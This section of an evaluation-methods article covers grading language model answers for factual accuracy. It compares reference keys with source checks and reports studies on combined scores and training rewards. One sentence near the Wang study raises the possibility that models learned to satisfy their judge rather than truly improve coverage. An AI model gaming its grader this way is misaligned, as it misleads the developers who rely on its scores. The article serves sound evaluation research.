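Agnoli and colleagues used both a reference key and a source check to score the overviews that Google displayed in September 2026 for 3,611 HealthBench questions. The two scores had almost no relation, which suggests that an evaluator can't run only the cheaper method and expect it to rank answers as the other would.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Rubric points earned, all criteria | 38.2% |
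| Cited statements that the cited page supports (estimate) | 56.7% |
| Factual statements without a citation, as a share of all statements | 20.8% |
| Rank correlation between support and the rubric score for accuracy and completeness | 0.01 |

The 56.7% covers only the statements with a citation that the researchers could check, about half of those in the overviews (12,175 of 24,060). Most of the others were headings, conversational remarks or factual statements without a citation. If the uncited factual statements count as unsupported, the supported share falls to about 40%.

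The correlation has a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.05. It was also 0.01 for accuracy alone and −0.04 for completeness alone.

Errors in the source check could have hidden a real relation. The classifier that compared statements with pages was stricter than people. Human coders judged 67 of 100 sampled statements supported, and the classifier recognized 51 of these (a sensitivity of 76.1%). It rejected 30 of the 33 that the coders judged unsupported (a specificity of 90.9%). Agnoli and colleagues used these two rates to correct the raw share of supported statements, which was 47.1%:

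corrected share = (raw share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = 0.380/0.670 = 0.567

Because the sample was small, the true share could be between 45.3% and 68.6%. Classifier errors of this size also shrink a correlation, by about a third if they are unrelated to the rubric score. Correcting for this would still leave the top of the correlation's interval below 0.1. The measurements are also noisy because the average overview had only about four checkable statements and GPT-4.1, which marked the rubrics, makes mistakes. Together, these problems could hide a weak relation but probably not a strong one.

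Another possible explanation is that the cited pages were weak. The overviews cited commercial publishers such as WebMD more often than Google's ordinary top results did, and an overview can faithfully repeat a page with little detail and still omit what a physician expects. Agnoli and colleagues scored the pages on two sets of credibility criteria. Rubric scores had a correlation of 0.10 with the first set (a qualified author or institution and a reminder to see a doctor) and −0.05 with the second (named authors, references, dates and disclosures). Page quality in this sense explains very little of the difference in rubric scores. But neither set measures whether a page's medical content is right, so the explanation remains open.

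Omissions probably matter more, because a source check can't detect them and they account for most of the accuracy points the overviews lost. Gemini may also write largely from what it learned in training and add the links afterward, but the researchers couldn't test this.

### Whether models rank differently

All the overviews came from one system. Across different models, the two scores could still rise together, because a better model may both cover more and make fewer mistakes.

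Liu and colleagues built FactRBench, a test of 1,096 questions, to measure both precision and recall. It measures recall against a reference key. For 649 prompts from real users, the key consists of facts from the answers of four leading models, after a source check removed the unsupported ones. For 447 questions from Reddit, it consists of facts from highly upvoted human answers. The test measures precision by checking each answer's claims against a stored collection of web pages, which is the same for every model.

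The table shows how six of the twelve models ranked. All of them are old, so only the pattern is of interest.

| Model | Precision, all questions | Recall, all questions | Precision, Reddit only | Recall, Reddit only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1st | 1st | 1st | 5th |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2nd | 2nd | 2nd | 1st |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3rd | 7th | 3rd | 3rd |
| Mistral-24B | 6th | 8th | 6th | 2nd |
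| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7th | 3rd | 7th | 7th |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 8th | 5th | 9th | 9th |

Qwen2.5-32B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet seem to have opposite strengths across all questions, but the contrast disappears on the Reddit questions, where people wrote the key. The key for the user prompts came from answers by Claude, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1-405B, and Liu and colleagues warn that this may inflate those models' recall. A key made from a model's own answers favors that model, and here this was enough to create an apparent difference in ranking.

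Across all twelve models, the rank correlation between precision and recall, calculated from the published scores, is about 0.82, both on all questions and on the Reddit questions alone. The two methods therefore rank the models similarly, but they can give very different scores to the same answer. For example, when a user asked why English is not the official language of the United States, Llama 3.1-70B replied that the country has no official language at the federal level and gave no reasons. Its answer scored 100% on precision and 34% on recall.

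The ranking can also depend on the kind of question. In April 2026, Jafari and colleagues compared six models using key points extracted from documents they retrieved for each question. On biographies, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the highest precision (14.1%) and recall (10.9%). On LongFact, a set of questions on 38 topics, it had the highest recall but the lowest precision.

| Model, on LongFact | Precision | Recall | F1 | Claims per answer (approximate) |
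|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28.6% | 44.4% | 30.4% | 60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 38.6% | 42.6% | 36.8% | 38 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 35.9% | 30.3% | 28.2% | 30 |

Gemini wrote about 60% more claims than GPT-4o mini but gained less than two points of recall. Length alone can make a model look better on a reference key and worse on a source check. The percentages are too low to reflect the models' real accuracy. A claim counted as supported only if the retrieved documents backed it, and the expected facts came from the same documents, so a poor search distorts both scores.

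### Putting two scores into one

The safest way to use both methods is to keep their scores separate. *DoGMaTiQ* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that does this. The framework, ARGUE, grades reports with citations, giving one score for the share of key points a report covers and another for how well its sentences cite their sources. But people who rank or train models often need a single number, and how they calculate it can determine which answer ranks higher.

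Precision and recall are usually combined with the harmonic mean, which stays closer to the lower score than an ordinary average does. The answer about the official language, with a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.34, gets 0.50 instead of the ordinary average of 0.67.

A stricter method is a gate, which gives credit for coverage only if no claim in the answer is unsupported:

gated score = coverage if every claim has support, otherwise 0

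A weighted sum is a milder method that adds a fixed bonus for a fully supported answer to the credit for coverage. The next table shows the results of all three methods for answers A and B about parking fines in Norbridge. It uses the grader's uncorrected scores on the key, including the false credit to answer A for the claim that leaves out the 14-day limit.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
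| Score on the key | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Precision | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Gated score | 0 | 0.60 |
| Weighted sum (half for full support, half for coverage) | 0.40 | 0.80 |

Every combination puts answer B first, although A leads on the key. Correcting the false credit would lower A's harmonic mean to 0.59.

In the harmonic mean, high coverage can make up for unsupported claims. A third answer that covered all five key points but had support for only 60% of its claims would score 0.75, the same as B, even though a driver would be much safer with B.

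The gate prevents this, but it penalizes small faults too heavily. If answer B added one harmless unsupported claim, such as the year the parking office opened, its harmonic mean would fall from 0.75 to 0.71, while its gated score would fall from 0.60 to zero. Longer answers are more likely to fail the gate. If each claim independently has a 98% chance of being supported, an answer with 20 claims passes 67% of the time, and one with 50 claims passes 36% of the time.

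A gate also magnifies the checker's mistakes. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims, the gate would fail 64% of flawless 20-claim answers. It therefore makes sense to gate only on serious errors and to have a person confirm them.

### What a gate does in training

In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied these choices as training rewards. For each question, two models drafted lists of required and optional key points, and another model merged the lists. Required points add up to 0.8 to the coverage score, in proportion to how many the answer covers. Optional points can add the remaining 0.2, but only if the answer covers every required point.

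They trained two small models with several rewards. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B. The weighted sum in the last row gives 0.5 for a fully supported answer, up to 0.4 for coverage, and 0.1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the original model.

| Reward | Fully supported answers | Coverage | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 |
| Full support only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 |
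| Coverage only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 |
| Weighted sum | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 |

Rewarding only full support reduced the number of claims. In early runs with the other model, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, answers shrank so fast that the researchers added a penalty for very short ones. The opposite reward made Qwen write more than twice as many claims, and more than nine in ten of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

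The weighted sum was the only reward that improved both models on full support and on two tests unlike the training data, one of creative writing and one scored with checklists. Wang and colleagues report that the gate described above, which multiplies coverage by the all-or-nothing support verdict, hurt performance on such tests, similarly to rewarding support alone. Their results table omits the gated version, so the size of the effect is unclear.

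The paper also describes its main coverage figures as gated, but the published averages can't be. After training on coverage alone, only 9.7% of Qwen's answers were fully supported. A gate would give every other answer a score of zero, so average coverage could not exceed 0.097, yet the table gives 0.546. It helps to check whether a gate applies before comparing coverage scores between papers.

These results come from two small models, and larger ones may react differently. Training and evaluation also used the same kind of key, so coverage may have improved partly because the models learned to satisfy a judge, a problem that Mahmoud and colleagues documented in detail.

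### Trusting the key first, then looking for evidence

The two methods can also work in sequence. FactForm, a grader by Feng and colleagues, accepts an answer that matches the reference and consults evidence about the others. It works as follows:

1. A model writes up to three Wikipedia searches from the question alone and condenses the results into a short factual note. It doesn't see the answer at this stage, so the answer can't steer the search.
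2. A judge fills in a form about the answer. The form asks whether the answer commits to anything, how it relates to the references, whether the note supports it, and whether it contains a false statement about the thing asked.
3. A program turns the form into a score. A match with the reference earns 1 whatever the note contains. Without a match, the answer gets 1 if the note supports it and 0 if the note contradicts it. If the note doesn't settle the matter, the score depends on how close the answer is to the reference or on the judge's own knowledge.
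4. A false statement about the thing asked cuts the score to a quarter, even after a match.
5. The final score is 90% this result and 10% the judge's own estimate that the answer is correct.

Feng and colleagues compared FactForm with eight traditional graders, from exact word matching to model judges given only the references. They used 998 answers from older systems to factual questions, and people looked up the facts for 400 of them. An estimated 30% of the answers that the key marked wrong were correct, while about 4% of those it marked right were incorrect. These results support the sequence because the key was reliable when it marked an answer right but not when it marked one wrong.

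The main measure was balanced error, which is the average of the mean score given to wrong answers and the mean amount by which scores for correct answers fell below 1.

| Grader | Score given to wrong answers | Shortfall on correct answers | Balanced error |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactForm | 0.073 | 0.082 | 0.077 |
| Best of the eight (a yes-or-no judge with references) | 0.027 | 0.198 | 0.112 |

All of FactForm's advantage comes from accepting correct answers that would otherwise be marked wrong, and it is more lenient toward wrong answers. On answers that the key marked right, the simple judge had a lower error (0.192 versus 0.244). When the key is complete and current, the extra step can therefore make grading less accurate, and it costs about four times as much per answer. The advantage also depends on the judge: when GPT-6.1 Terra replaced DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, FactForm's balanced error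 was no longer lower than that of the traditional graders.

Nearly all of these answers were short, and Feng and colleagues did not test long ones, where a match is evidence for only one of many claims.

An evaluator could still apply the sequence to individual claims. Claims that match a sourced key point would get the key's verdict, and the evaluator would check the rest against sources. For answer A, this would reduce the number of claims to source-check from 12 to 8. But the grader had wrongly matched the claim about putting the fine on hold, so that claim would go unchecked and A's precision would be 8/12 instead of 7/12. A claim has to include every condition in the key point to count as a match, and a sample of matched claims is worth source-checking anyway.

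### Research reports

Research reports need both methods most, because they are long, cite many sources and draw conclusions that no single page contains. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) grades these reports on seven dimensions. A model judge scores five, including whether the report fulfills the request and whether its analysis is sound, using 101 fixed rubric items and an expert's notes on what a report about that topic should contain. A separate module scores the other two, which cover evidence, by checking claims against the cited sources.

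The module also checks many claims that have no citation of their own. For example, a report might cite a source for the statement that certain solar cells exceeded 45% efficiency, then attribute the increase to layers of different semiconductors in the next sentence. The module links the second sentence to the first and checks it against the same source. It can't do this for a later claim that the panels withstand a Category 4 hurricane, because nothing earlier in the report provides a source for that claim. DEER doesn't verify such claims, so they need a separate search.

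The model judges agreed more closely with human experts when they had the expert notes. On 45 reports, the average correlation between five model judges and human experts was 0.64 with the rubric items alone and 0.73 with the notes, compared with 0.81 between two experts. The tasks and notes come from questions in Humanity's Last Exam, some of which have wrong answers. Two experts worked on each task, but an error they both missed would carry over into the grading.

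DEER's overall score is the average of its seven dimension scores, each from 1 to 10. The first two columns of the table below show the averages of the published scores within each group.

| System | Five quality dimensions | Two evidence dimensions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning, no search | 6.99 | 3.14 | 5.89 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 6.91 | 5.87 | 6.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, deep research | 6.05 | 5.81 | 5.98 |
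| OpenAI deep research | 6.33 | 6.93 | 6.50 |

GPT-5.2 without search wrote the best reports by four of the five quality measures, but scored only 2.11 for the integrity of its information. Its overall score is still within 0.1 of the score for Claude's deep research system, because quality counts for five sevenths of the total. If quality and evidence had equal weight, the gap would be almost 0.9. The evidence score is based only on the sources that a report cites, so a report can score low even if its claims are true.

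*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) checks sources more selectively. Its test has 40 tasks and 360 reports from nine systems. A judge marks each report against its own criteria and also compares reports in pairs. The judge requests a source check only when the result could change a verdict. The findings go back to the judge instead of forming a separate score.

In one case, a report on removing alcohol from wine described the temperatures used in a spinning cone column. The study it cited was about a different process, so the judge lowered one evidence score from 4 to 3. In another case, the judge raised the score from 4 to 5 after a check confirmed a technical explanation of memory use.

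Such corrections did not change the overall result. The system agreed with a human reviewer's preference on 69 of 80 pairs of reports, with or without the findings from source checks. A judge that read both reports in full agreed on 67, too small a difference to show which is better. Agreement was lowest on the quality of the evidence, at 58.75%.

This is weak grounds for skipping source checks. The reviewer saw the question and two anonymous reports but not the results of the checks, so the preferences may not reflect errors that can be found only by consulting the sources. The checker also made mistakes, in some cases leading the judge to lower a score because a source was inaccessible. Wu and colleagues' result mainly shows that agreement with readers' preferences is a poor measure of what a source check contributes.

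### Choosing a procedure

The right combination depends on how fast the facts change, what an error would cost, and whether a model will train on the score.

| Situation | Reference key | Source check | Combining the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable facts | Main method, with a source for every point | A random sample of the claims outside the key | Separate scores, or a harmonic mean for ranking |
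| Fast-changing facts | A list of questions that the answer should settle | Main method, against the current primary source | Separate scores |
| High-stakes advice | Essential points and specific dangerous errors | Every claim that a reader might act on, against primary sources | A gate on serious errors that a person has confirmed |
| Research reports | Expert notes on the expected content | Cited and uncited claims that the conclusions depend on | Separate scores for content and evidence |
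| Training rewards | Credit for coverage and penalties for errors | Support for the answer's claims | A weighted sum without a gate |

When the facts are stable, checking a sample of claims is enough to show whether the answers contain much that the key misses. A random sample of 200 claims gives a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way, or somewhat more if many of the claims come from the same answers.

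Li and colleagues write key points as questions with separate answers, which helps with facts that change. In their example, the question is the height of the Statue of Liberty, and both "305 feet" and "93 meters" are correct. They designed the format mainly for sources in several languages, but it also suits a changing fact. A Norbridge key could include the question of how long drivers have to appeal, and the grader would look up the current limit on the day of grading. Model-written keys in this format are a limited substitute for human work. They ranked systems much as human-written keys did (a Kendall's tau of 0.734), but agreed less with grading done entirely by people (0.505).

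Stored documents go out of date as well. The answer that the United States has no official language had perfect precision when checked against the pages in FactRBench, but Executive Order 14224 made English the official language in March 2025. Evaluators who store pages to make a test repeatable should therefore also record the pages' date.

Graders of high-stakes advice need a list of specific errors to check for, because they miss too much when they are only told to look for mistakes. In the test by Agnoli and colleagues, 93.4% of the overviews to which the general criterion of "no factually incorrect information" applied met it. But for 2,065 of the questions, physicians had named a particular inaccurate or harmful claim, such as advice to check a drug's blood level every two weeks when it can become toxic within days. The overviews made at least one such claim in 22.2% of these cases,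 as did 28% of those that had passed the general check. No list covers every danger, so the source check should still include every claim a reader might act on.

If the budget is too small to check every claim in a research report, the evaluator can start with the main conclusions and work back to the claims that support them. Checking only the sentences with citations would reward a system for leaving its doubtful claims uncited.

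Developers should track each part of the reward separately during training, because a rising total can hide falling support. They should also regularly grade a fresh set of answers with a different grader and a key that the model has never trained on. A sudden increase or decrease in answer length is an early sign of trouble.

### What to report

Readers can interpret a score only if they know where it came from, so evaluators should always report a combined score next to the separate scores from the reference key and the primary sources.

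The report should also include an estimate of grader error, based on a human-checked sample that contains every kind of verdict. The correction Agnoli and colleagues used requires both the grader's sensitivity and its specificity. Their sample of 100 statements left an uncertainty range of 23 percentage points, and a sample four times as large would roughly halve that range.

The table shows what to include, with invented details for a test that contains answer A.

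| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Both scores, with counts | Answer A met 4 of 5 key points, and 7 of its 12 claims had support |
| Version of the key | Version 2, checked against the parking rules in force on March 1, 2026 |
| Type of source | The town's own documents, found independently of the links in the answer |
| Treatment of unsettled claims | 4 claims not settled and counted as unsupported, 1 contradicted, none unchecked |
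| Error of the key grader | People rejected 9 of 100 sampled credits and would have given credit in 4 of 100 sampled refusals |
| Error of the source checker | It accepted 88 of 100 claims that people judged supported and rejected 93 of 100 that they judged unsupported |
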